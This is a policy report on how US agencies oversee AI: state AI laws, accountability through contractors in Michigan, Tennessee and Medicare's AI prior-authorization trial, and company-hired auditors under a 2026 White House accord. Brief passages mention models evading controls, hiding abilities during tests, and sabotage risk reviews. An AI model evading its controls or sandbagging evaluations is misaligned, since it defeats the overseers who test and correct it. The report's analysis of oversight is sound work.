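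Complaints may work better in Colorado than in New York City. Colorado requires a company that uses an automated tool in a decision about someone's job or loan to say so beforehand and to explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days. The company must also keep records for three years, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026). If companies comply, rejected applicants will know that software played a part, and investigators will have documents to request.

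Colorado's attorney general has sole power to enforce the state's new AI law and can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. In some cases, a company first gets 60 days to fix the problem. It is unclear how many lawyers and technical specialists the office can assign to enforcement.

Colorado's law applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* explains that the attorney general must offer guidance on that phrase in rules due by January 1. If the rules let each company decide how much influence its software has, Colorado will repeat New York City's mistake.

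An Illinois law requiring employers to tell employees when they use AI in employment decisions took effect in January 2026 without final rules on the form and timing of the notice. The legislature left those rules to the state's Department of Human Rights, which published a draft and then postponed the rulemaking, according to a mid-June account by the Washington Legal Foundation.

### California's emergency office

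California gave some duties under its frontier AI law, SB 53, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

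The choice makes some sense because the office already takes urgent reports around the clock and houses the state's cybersecurity centre. It cannot fine a developer, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The office's main duty is to receive reports, which it can do without enforcement power.

A lack of expertise is a more likely weakness. Someone has to read a developer's account of a model that evaded its controls, judge whether the account is complete and decide whom to warn. SB 53 did not itself appropriate money for that work. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office's first yearly summary is not due until January 1, 2027, so outsiders have had little chance to see how well the office does this work.

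### New York State's new office in an old regulator

New York State's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version, passed in June 2025, would have sent safety incident reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes, including a new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services.

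The department supervises banks and insurers, and since 2017 has made them report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. The RAISE Act gives AI developers the same deadline for reporting safety incidents. The department therefore has experience handling urgent reports from large companies, though not judging AI models. The new office will publish yearly reports and can write rules, while the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

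The act also lets the department charge large developers for the office's running costs, much as it already charges the banks and insurers it supervises. This protects the office from some of the budget pressure that other bodies face. However, only a few companies are large enough to be charged, and they have an interest in keeping the office small.

### Texas and the problem of proving intent

The Texas attorney general enforces the state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. The act bars companies from developing or using AI systems with the intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. The attorney general can demand descriptions of a system's purpose, training data and known limitations. A company usually has 60 days to correct a violation, after which penalties range from $10,000 to $200,000 per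 violation.

These powers give the office better access to information than a complaint alone would. But under Texas law, unequal results are not enough to prove intent to discriminate. An impact ratio of 0.5 alone would not prove a violation, so investigators would need evidence of the company's intent.

The attorney general's office has shown that it can win large technology cases under older laws. In 2024 it obtained a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta over facial recognition, and settled with Pieces Technologies over claims about the accuracy of its AI for hospitals. The Meta case was the first under a biometric privacy law that was already more than ten years old. Few or no cases in the AI act's first year would therefore be weak evidence about whether the office can enforce it.

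### Which laws have a record?

| Law | Body responsible | Status in December 2026 | What outsiders can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | DCWP | Enforced since July 2023 | Two years of enforcement, which state auditors found ineffective |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | In force for eleven months | Legal design, but not the handling of reports |
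| Texas, AI governance act | Attorney general | In force for eleven months | Legal design, and the office's record under older laws |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Attorney general | Starts January 2027 | The failure to start the 2024 act on time |
| New York State, RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Starts January 2027 | Legal design only |

Only Local Law 144 has a long enough record to show how an existing department performed. One city law is weak evidence about existing departments in general, especially since DCWP's difficulties came partly from a narrow definition and from violations that applicants cannot see. Colorado's delays are evidence about its legislature and the opposition to the act, not about whether the attorney general could enforce it.

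### Would a new body have done better?

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. The board would have approved auditor requirements and changes to the definition of a covered model. The attorney general would still have taken violators to court. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings.

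Under SB 53, which has no such board, the state's Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's definitions each year, and they take effect only if the legislature passes them. The board could have acted faster as models changed, and would have had expertise from the start. But its first regulations would not have been due until January 2027, so by now it would have little more of a track record than the bodies under SB 53.

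A new agency can take years to start enforcing the law. California voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in November 2020 and gave it legal powers, a single subject and a guaranteed budget of about $10 million a year. It missed its July 2022 deadline for rules and finished the first set in March 2023. It announced its first fine for breaking the main privacy act, against Honda, in March 2025, more than four years after the vote. DCWP, an existing department, began enforcing Local Law 144 about twenty months after the council passed it, but enforced it badly.

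A specialised AI office in New York City would probably have read the 32 companies' audits more carefully, since finding the extra problems took attention and some technical knowledge. It might also have noticed that the hotline was losing complaints. But it would have worked under the same narrow definition and would still have lacked information about which employers use the software. An employer register, or a duty to send every audit to the city, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, would help either kind of body.

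Independence is a better reason to create a new body when a government has to check its own AI. Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez told StateScoop that oversight of the city's AI "had to be separate", after the previous administration disclosed little about the tools it was testing or whether anyone had checked them for bias. The argument is weaker for oversight of private employers, which DCWP has no obvious reason to protect.

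Won's bill would keep DCWP's existing powers and add a team that works only on AI, much as the RAISE Act does at the Department of Financial Services. This seems a sensible compromise for New York City, because the department can already bring cases, so the new team would not have to build its own legal operation. The team would help much less if the department left it to wait for complaints.

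## What happens to accountability when the work passes through contractors?

New York City can fine an employer under Local Law 144, but it has little power over the vendor that wrote the employer's hiring software. Public agencies face a similar difficulty with the AI they use. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues point out in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) that agencies buy most of it from private vendors. An agency may have to defend a decision in court even though none of its staff can inspect the software behind it. A *delivery chain* is the sequence of organisations that provide a public service that uses AI: the public agency, its main contractor, any subcontractors and the supplier of the AI model.

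### What each party knows, controls and promises

Suppose a state agency that pays housing benefits hires a main contractor to run its computer system. The contractor hires a smaller company to build a tool that flags suspicious claims, and the tool relies on a general-purpose model from a large AI developer. Contracts vary, but the parties' positions would typically be as follows.

| Party | Knows | Controls | Promises by contract | Legal claims it may face |
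|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency | The law, the complaints that reach it and the results of appeals | Eligibility rules and whether to use the system | Payment | Claims over unlawful decisions, though states are immune from many suits for damages |
| Main contractor | How the parts fit together and how the system performs | Settings and daily operation | Delivery dates, reliability and sometimes accuracy | Breach of contract, from the agency; claims from benefit applicants are possible but hard to win |
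| Subcontractor | Its tool's code and test results | The tool's rules and updates | A tool that meets the main contractor's specification | Breach of contract, from the main contractor |
| Model supplier | How it trained the model and some of the model's weaknesses | The model, its safeguards and when to replace it | Access to the model, usually on standard terms that limit liability | Breach of those terms, from its customer |

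A contract usually binds only the parties that signed it. A subcontractor that discovers its tool flags too many large families may therefore have to tell the main contractor but not the agency. The agency can avoid this by requiring its main contractor to put the same reporting terms in every subcontract.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why an organisation at the end of a chain of suppliers may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep the information confidential, or may not know that it created the risk. The risk may also come from how several suppliers' products interact, and so appear only when the whole system is in use.

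The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that AI makes this harder because the contributors are increasingly separate companies, linked by flows of data. The head of a single organisation can order staff to explain what they did, but nobody has that power over a whole supply chain. Each company can see its immediate suppliers and customers but little beyond them, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon".

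Outsiders see even less. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search of more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The paper warns that the map omits private deals. The map is also most complete around the 36 large model providers it started from, so it could easily miss a small subcontractor to a state benefits agency.

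Fault reports can get lost as they pass through a chain of contractors. Suppose a claimant reports that the housing tool has wrongly flagged her. Her report has to pass from the help desk to the subcontractor, the main contractor, the agency's contract manager and finally the agency's oversight office. To use invented numbers, if 80 percent of reports get through each of these four handoffs, hers has about a 41 percent chance of reaching the oversight office. If one company has a reason to play down faults and passes on only 30 percent, the chance falls to about 15 percent.

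This assumes that the links fail independently. A fault that harms thousands of people will produce many reports, and at least one will probably get through, so rare faults are the most likely to go unnoticed. A direct line from claimants to the oversight office would help even if it were unreliable. If it worked 60 percent of the time, the chance of a report getting through would rise from 41 percent with the original chain alone to about 76 percent with both.

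### Michigan's false fraud findings

Two American cases show how courts have responded when a contractor-built system failed. Both systems automated decisions using programmed rules, so the cases are precedents for modern AI rather than examples of it.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to handle benefits and detect fraud. Fast Enterprises supplied the main software, SAS Institute supplied fraud-detection software, and CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project. For almost two years, the agency let MiDAS make fraud determinations without human review.

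In a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, the claimants described how this worked. MiDAS sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 every week. If she truthfully reported no income for the later weeks, the system treated the difference as fraud. It then sent her a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer checked, and counted it against her if she did not reply within ten days. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

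The agency later reviewed 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided alone and found that about 93 percent of the fraud findings were wrong. In another group of cases, in which staff had played some part, about 44 percent were wrong. Human involvement may have prevented some errors, although the two groups may also have differed in other ways. The 44 percent error rate still shows that a person can take part in decisions without making them reliable.

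The claimants had to pursue the agency and its contractors separately. States are generally immune from damages claims in federal court, so the *Cahoo* plaintiffs filed their federal suit against individual officials and the three companies. They argued that the defendants had deprived them of property without due process, meaning proper notice and a fair chance to respond. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the due process claim against the officials go forward. But in 2023 it rejected the remaining claims, and no court found any of the companies liable.

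The case against the agency itself, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, went through the state courts. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the agency for violating their due process rights under the state constitution. That October the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

Michigan's use of contractors did not protect the agency from liability, but the settlement came nine years after MiDAS started, and the public paid for it. The agency could have prevented much of the harm by requiring a person to check each finding before it demanded money. The evidence therefore fits a failure of management as well as a lack of knowledge about the software.

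### Tennessee's Medicaid system

Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, provides health insurance mainly to people on low incomes. In 2019 it introduced an eligibility system that the consulting firm Deloitte had built. People who lost their coverage sued in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, and in August 2024 a federal district court ruled that TennCare had violated Medicaid law, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The judge found that the system often failed to load the right data, assigned people to the wrong households and made incorrect eligibility decisions.

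The defendant was TennCare's director, and Deloitte was not a party to the case. Federal rules require each state to make a single agency responsible for its Medicaid programme, so Tennessee could hire someone to build the system but kept its legal duty towards enrolled patients. A court order against TennCare can still affect Deloitte's software, because the agency must have the faults corrected. The contract determines whether the contractor or the taxpayer pays for the corrections.

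### How Medicare pays its AI reviewers

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, now has a delivery chain that uses AI. Doctors have rarely needed advance approval to treat patients in traditional Medicare. That changed on January 1, 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and applies to more than a dozen services, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators.

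Six companies review the treatment requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision about the trial, describes the process. A doctor can ask the company for approval before treating a patient, either directly or through the regional claims contractor, a private insurer that already processes Medicare bills. The doctor can also treat the patient first and send a bill, which the company reviews before Medicare pays. In both cases, the claims contractor generally follows the company's decision to pay or refuse. CMS waived legal provisions that might have restricted who could do these reviews.

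Medicare pays its regional claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the money it saves when they refuse a request or a bill. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases the payment for refusing a request on the average regional cost of the service, adjusted by a discount, a payment rate and a quality score. The share can reach 20 percent, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued CMS for records about the trial.

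Suppose a procedure costs Medicare $1,000 and the company's share is 20 percent. The company earns $200 if it refuses the request and nothing if it approves it. CMS cuts the payment when a company is slow or inaccurate, but according to the records EFF obtained, low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent. In this example, a company with poor scores would still earn at least $180 for a refusal.

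CMS has a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. A company earns nothing for a refusal that it or an appeal later overturns. It is paid only once per patient for a given service, however many times the doctor resubmits the request, and it pays for every review. A company could therefore lose money by refusing a well-documented request if the doctor is likely to try again.

The safeguard works less well when a doctor or patient gives up. A doctor whose request fails can resubmit it without limit and ask to speak to a clinician. But a formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused the bill, which is a large financial risk if the procedure is expensive. If the patient goes without the treatment, the company keeps its payment.

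Experience in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, suggests that few people appeal refusals. The Becker's article *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* cites a 2018 federal inspector general's report, which found that 75 percent of appeals against refused requests succeeded. The same report found that patients and providers had appealed only about 1 percent of refusals. People probably appeal the strongest cases, so the figure does not show that 75 percent of all refusals were mistakes. But a penalty that depends on appeals will miss any mistake that nobody contests.

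### Who checks the companies?

A licensed clinician must review every refusal. CMS also audits the companies' decisions and scores their speed and accuracy. It can require a corrective plan, withhold payment or end a company's participation. On paper, CMS therefore has ample authority over its contractors and a right to see their work.

CMS started to use these powers within weeks. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March 2026. In New Jersey, Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, although it was supposed to decide within three days. In Arizona, Zyter had sent no decision letters at all. CMS told Virtix Health, which covers Washington, that its "denial patterns" raised questions. Innovaccer missed an extended deadline to open its online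 portal in Ohio, and CMS threatened to withhold its payments.

Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, and said its clinical reviews had not suffered. A month before the launch, Innovaccer had warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that the company planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. CMS went ahead on schedule, six months after announcing the trial. It had the authority to delay the start, so it shares responsibility for the problems caused by starting too early.

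Some failures occurred in handoffs between companies. According to RISE's *New report*, doctors said that regional claims contractors had rejected approval numbers issued by the WISeR companies. Tracking numbers the doctors needed for payment often arrived days late. A doctor whose request was approved but whose bill is unpaid then has to find out which contractor made the mistake.

CMS could see delays and missing letters in its contractors' status reports. It is less clear whether CMS can judge the clinical decisions, or whether the required clinicians review the AI's recommendations carefully. A clinician who agrees with the software within seconds satisfies the formal requirement but may catch few errors. House Democrats have asked when CMS will share the findings of its first audit. EFF requested tests of the companies' software for accuracy and bias, and says little is known yet about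 the AI systems.

### What had WISeR done by late 2026?

The trial quickly reduced the number of treatments. A study in the medical journal *JAMA* compared patients in the six states with those elsewhere, using electronic health records from 2024 through June 2026. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, steroid injections for back pain fell 15 percent relative to the trend in other states, and the other targeted services fell about 20 percent. Use of the services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, which makes it more likely that the new reviews caused the drop.

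The effect on injections weakened from 21 percent in the first three months to 9 percent in the next three. Doctors may have learned what documents the companies wanted, or the companies may have fixed their early problems. The effect on the other services weakened less, from 21 to 18 percent. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said in Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) that the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. CMS wanted fewer useless treatments, but the drop would be a serious failure if patients needed the care.

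EFF's records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that in Texas, about 62 percent of requests were approved on first submission and 84 percent after further review. This implies that more than half of the initial refusals there were reversed. Some of the first requests may have lacked documents, so the reversals do not prove that the companies had misjudged the patients' needs.

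The evidence that patients waited longer is better. Hanson reports that sixteen Washington hospitals told their state association in April that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, found that doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape, while officials defended advance approval as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs. The hospitals and doctors have a financial interest in fewer reviews, but CMS's own letters confirm many of the delays.

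Congress had less chance to check the plan than the law requires. GAO concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted its notice to Congress before the trial took effect. Hanson quotes GAO's finding that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the notice, and the trial was still running in early December.

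A patient who exhausts Medicare's internal appeals and goes to court still sues the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the company that refused the treatment. CMS has kept legal responsibility for the decisions but moved much of the work, and the knowledge of how the AI reaches its recommendations, to its contractors.

### Which duties stay with federal agencies?

OMB set the general rules in two April 2025 memoranda. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Both leave the main oversight duties with the agency, even when a contractor supplies the system.

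M-25-21 applies its strictest requirements to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The agency must then monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. If a system does not meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. A contractor may run the tests or gather the data, but the agency must make sure the work is adequate.

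The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used to allocate care under public insurance, which seems to describe WISeR. CMS could argue that clinicians decide every refusal, so the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision. Whether that is true depends on how independently the clinicians work.

Under M-25-22, agencies should include contract terms that protect government data, require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features, and let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly. Agencies should also avoid depending so heavily on one vendor that they cannot leave. It is less clear how far M-25-22 applies to WISeR because, as GAO notes, CMS replaced its traditional acquisition-based approach with payments from savings.

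Agencies need specialists to carry out these duties. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that some officials had difficulty reaching data scientists and other experts who could evaluate vendors' proposals, and that officials also struggled to understand what AI would cost. The audit examined 13 purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. That is too few to estimate how common the shortage is, but these agencies include some of the government's largest buyers of technology, and smaller agencies are unlikely to find experts more easily.

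None of the four agencies was ready to share what it had learned from buying AI, although OMB had told agencies to do so through an online repository. GAO found that their policies did not require them to collect such lessons, according to HSToday's *GAO*, although Collins (2026), in *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report*, writes that the policies prohibited it. By GAO's account, the agencies could have collected the lessons, so this was a management failure and not a lack of authority. Without them, an agency that negotiates a good clause on testing or data rights cannot easily pass it on to the next buyer. Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026) reported that all four agreed with GAO's recommendations.

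### Can buyers rely on what vendors disclose?

An agency without its own specialists may ask the vendor to describe the product. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, mostly American state and local governments, created the AI FactSheet form for this purpose. It has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a system's training data, performance and intended use.

To study how well the form works, Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine people at vendors and ten at public agencies, for about 20 hours in total. Two researchers with expertise in AI governance also reviewed 39 completed forms, because many purchasing officers lack the technical knowledge to assess the answers. The reviewers found that the forms often lacked the detail on design, evaluation and governance that agencies needed.

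Agencies hoped to use the form to assess risks and check whether a product was suitable, but vendors often saw it as marketing or a routine task, partly because the coalition publishes completed forms and requires them from vendors that want to join. A frank answer about a system's failures could help a competitor or give evidence to someone planning a lawsuit. The coalition's review mainly checks whether a form is complete, leaving each government to judge its accuracy.

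Suppose a vendor writes on an agency's form that its translation tool is "95 percent accurate". That answer completes the form, but the agency still needs to know which languages the vendor tested, what it counted as an error and whether the test used documents like the agency's own.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms work better for starting a conversation than for assessment. That seems right, though the evidence is limited. Their interviewees came from organisations already involved with the form or with evaluating AI, and 39 forms cannot represent every public purchase. Vendors that volunteer for a transparency scheme are probably more open than average, so the forms may understate the general problem.

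### Hiring software with several suppliers

An employer may buy parts of its hiring software from different vendors. One company's program may read résumés and another's may rank applicants, while the employer may choose the score needed for an interview. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that each part can seem fair on its own and still contribute to discrimination when combined with the others.

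In a hypothetical hiring system, a résumé reader correctly records every gap in employment, for men and women alike. A ranking program deducts a few points for each gap, which has little effect while the employer interviews most applicants. Then the employer, unaware of the deduction, raises the passing score. The lost points now exclude many women who took time off to care for children, although the résumé reader made no errors and the ranking program did not change.

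Sharma and Molamohammadi reviewed research from three academic databases and analysed the EU AI Act, Local Law 144 and Colorado's 2024 act, which the state has since replaced. They did not test any hiring systems, so they explain how responsibility can become divided but do not measure how often this hides discrimination. They find that laws often hold employers responsible for tools they cannot inspect. Vendors control the algorithm but may not see how it performs with a particular employer's applicants.

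An employer could detect bias without seeing any code, by comparing the shares of men and women who enter the process with their shares among those who get interviews. So they go too far when they also argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated. Their argument is stronger for finding the cause of the bias, because the employer would need each vendor's help to learn whether the reader, the ranking or the passing score produced the gap. But the employer can stop using the system once it finds a gap, even if it doesn't yet know who is responsible.

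### Does contracting out remove accountability?

Courts have generally placed legal liability on the body that the law made responsible for the decision, whoever supplied the software. Michigan paid the settlement, TennCare lost in court, and patients challenge WISeR's decisions by suing the government.

Contractors can be harder to sue than agencies. People harmed by a decision seldom have a contract with the company that built the system, and they may struggle to prove that its work caused their loss. A federal contractor that followed valid instructions may also share some of the government's immunity. But the Supreme Court held in *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016) that this immunity does not protect a contractor that violates both federal law and the government's explicit instructions.

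The claim is much more accurate about knowledge and control. An agency that has never seen a system's code or test results cannot properly explain a decision, and may have to ask a contractor to correct it. The public also has less access, because federal freedom of information law covers agencies' records but generally does not cover documents that only a contractor holds. EFF had to sue to get CMS's records, and even a successful lawsuit cannot produce test results that CMS never collected.

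Contracts can also make an agency's work easier to supervise. CMS set a three-day deadline, measured its contractors against it and threatened to stop paying one of them. An agency that does the same work itself may have no comparable deadline and cannot withhold payment from itself. But CMS must rely on contractors to correct faults that it might otherwise have fixed directly.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the organisation using an AI system should remain primarily responsible, while regulators also hold suppliers accountable for the risks they understand and control. This is better than dividing the blame equally, because a claimant would be worse off than under the present rules if the agency could blame five other companies whenever she complained. She should be able to bring one claim against the agency, which could then pursue the supplier at fault.

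### Audit rights, disclosure clauses and indemnities

An *audit right* lets the agency examine a contractor's system and records. It is the most useful of the common contract terms for finding faults, because the agency does not have to rely on the contractor's description. But audits require experts, and GAO's findings suggest that they are scarce. The right must also extend to subcontractors. In the housing example, an agency that could inspect only the main contractor might find complete records of how the system ran but nothing about why the tool flagged particular families.

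Vendors can update a model after it has been audited, and Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, warns that these updates can undermine earlier commitments on auditing and monitoring. An agency could keep a fixed set of past cases and run them through each new version before the vendor introduces it. If the current version of the housing tool flags 3 percent of the families in those cases and the new version flags 9 percent, the agency has a reason to stop the update. This takes less expertise than inspecting a model, but the contract must give the agency notice of each update and time to test it.

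*Disclosure clauses* require a vendor to report facts such as test results, incidents and changes of supplier. They take little effort to enforce when the answer is easy to check, as with a list of subcontractors, but they work less well when the vendor must report its own mistakes. The FactSheet study suggests that vendors hold back when disclosure is voluntary and public. A binding duty to report confidentially to the agency should produce more candid answers, but the public would have to rely on the agency to act on them.

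An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses, such as the cost of a lawsuit. It can give a vendor a financial reason to prevent errors, especially if the vendor would otherwise lose only a small part of its fee. Its value depends on the vendor's ability to pay and on any cap in the contract. If a small subcontractor promised to cover a $20 million settlement but had only $2 million in assets and insurance, someone else would have to pay the other $18 million. Vendors also commonly exclude losses caused by the customer's own settings or instructions, so an agency and its vendor may spend years arguing about whether the agency or the software caused the harm.

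An indemnity also takes effect only after someone brings a claim. In Michigan, it might have saved taxpayers some or all of the settlement, but people would still have lost wages and tax refunds years earlier. An agency that expects the vendor to pay for any lawsuit may also have less reason to look for errors itself.

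## Can auditors hired by AI companies carry a public oversight duty?

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on September 29, 2026, AI companies will choose the auditors who inspect them, whereas a public agency that hires a contractor can choose who inspects the contractor's work. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Their external auditors, outside organisations that check a company's systems or controls, will have an oversight duty but no legal powers to go with it.

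### What did the companies promise?

The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that each company's board would independently review the auditors' reports. The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed on a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets it out:

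- **By December 31, 2026,** each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027,** it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor started work months later.

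The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to give it legal force.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its vice chairs include Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump chose in 2025 to run Pentagon research, the federal personnel agency and the FTC. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that Clayton wants the group to assess AI's risks and opportunities while preventing rules that stifle innovation. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on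 October 15 and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, partly on "model control and accountability". The task force has 120 days to do its work. If that period began on October 15, it will end around February 12, after all the companies' deadlines.

No published document appears to let the task force demand an auditor's report, and a president cannot create such a power without Congress. Its members' agencies may have some leverage. The FTC has used its power over deceptive practices against companies that falsely claimed to follow Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for transferring personal data from Europe. It could try the same with an AI company that advertised an independent audit it never had. That would punish the false claim but would not help the government see the findings of audits that did take place.

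Under the reported terms, the findings go to the company's board, and the terms do not mention publication. A board can dismiss a chief executive, so its review has some value. But directors also answer to shareholders, who may lose money if the board delays a model.

### What would the auditors audit against?

Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards. This gives auditors time to learn how a company works, and they may notice that a draft standard is impossible to check.

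The bigger problem is that the companies seem to be writing the standards themselves. The White House statement in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) refers to "minimum internal standards", and no government body is publicly known to be drafting common ones. Suppose one company's standard requires software to scan every session in which an AI agent works on its code, while another's requires scanning one in a hundred. Both companies could pass an honest audit, and anyone who read only the results would think them equally careful.

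California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so auditors could start by checking a company's conduct against its framework. But the company writes the framework, so it would still be setting the standard it is audited against.

Some useful checks need little expertise in AI. Anthropic disclosed in August that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An auditor with access to the company's logs could have checked whether the filters ran everywhere they were supposed to. Judging whether a model might hide its abilities during a test is much harder, and few organisations can do it.

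The accord lets companies choose between these kinds of work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as covering "auditors or evaluators". A large accounting or consulting firm could check whether a company followed its procedures, while a specialist laboratory could assess whether the procedures are good enough. The government has published no qualifications for either. Anthropic set its own, which include expertise in assessing frontier models and holding no equity in Anthropic. It is working with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models; SecureBio, which studies biological risks; and the consulting firm Accenture.

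### Authority, access, capacity and independence

A hired auditor has only the authority its contract gives it. It can resign, but it cannot compel a company to hand over a document or delay a release. That may be enough power if its only duty is to inform the board, but it is too little if the government relies on the auditor to keep dangerous models off the market.

*Access* also depends on the company, which can give an auditor either a desk and a login or only a folder of selected documents. *Capacity* will vary even more, because the accord sets no minimum number of staff or hours.

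An auditor also needs *independence*, meaning that it can report bad news without losing money, work or friends. Authority, access and capacity do not guarantee this. Auditors know that a company that dislikes their findings can hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo and three other economists (2013) found that these auditors reported 7 percent of plants above the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report that a plant met the limit when it didn't, and the plants they audited cut pollution.

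The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Pollution is also easier to recheck than an opinion on whether a model is safe. This probably makes the problem worse for AI, because an auditor who slants an opinion is less likely to get caught than one who invents a pollution reading.

### What METR could and could not establish

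METR's work for Anthropic, which began before the accord, is the best available evidence of what a skilled outside reviewer can achieve with a willing company. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk report with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

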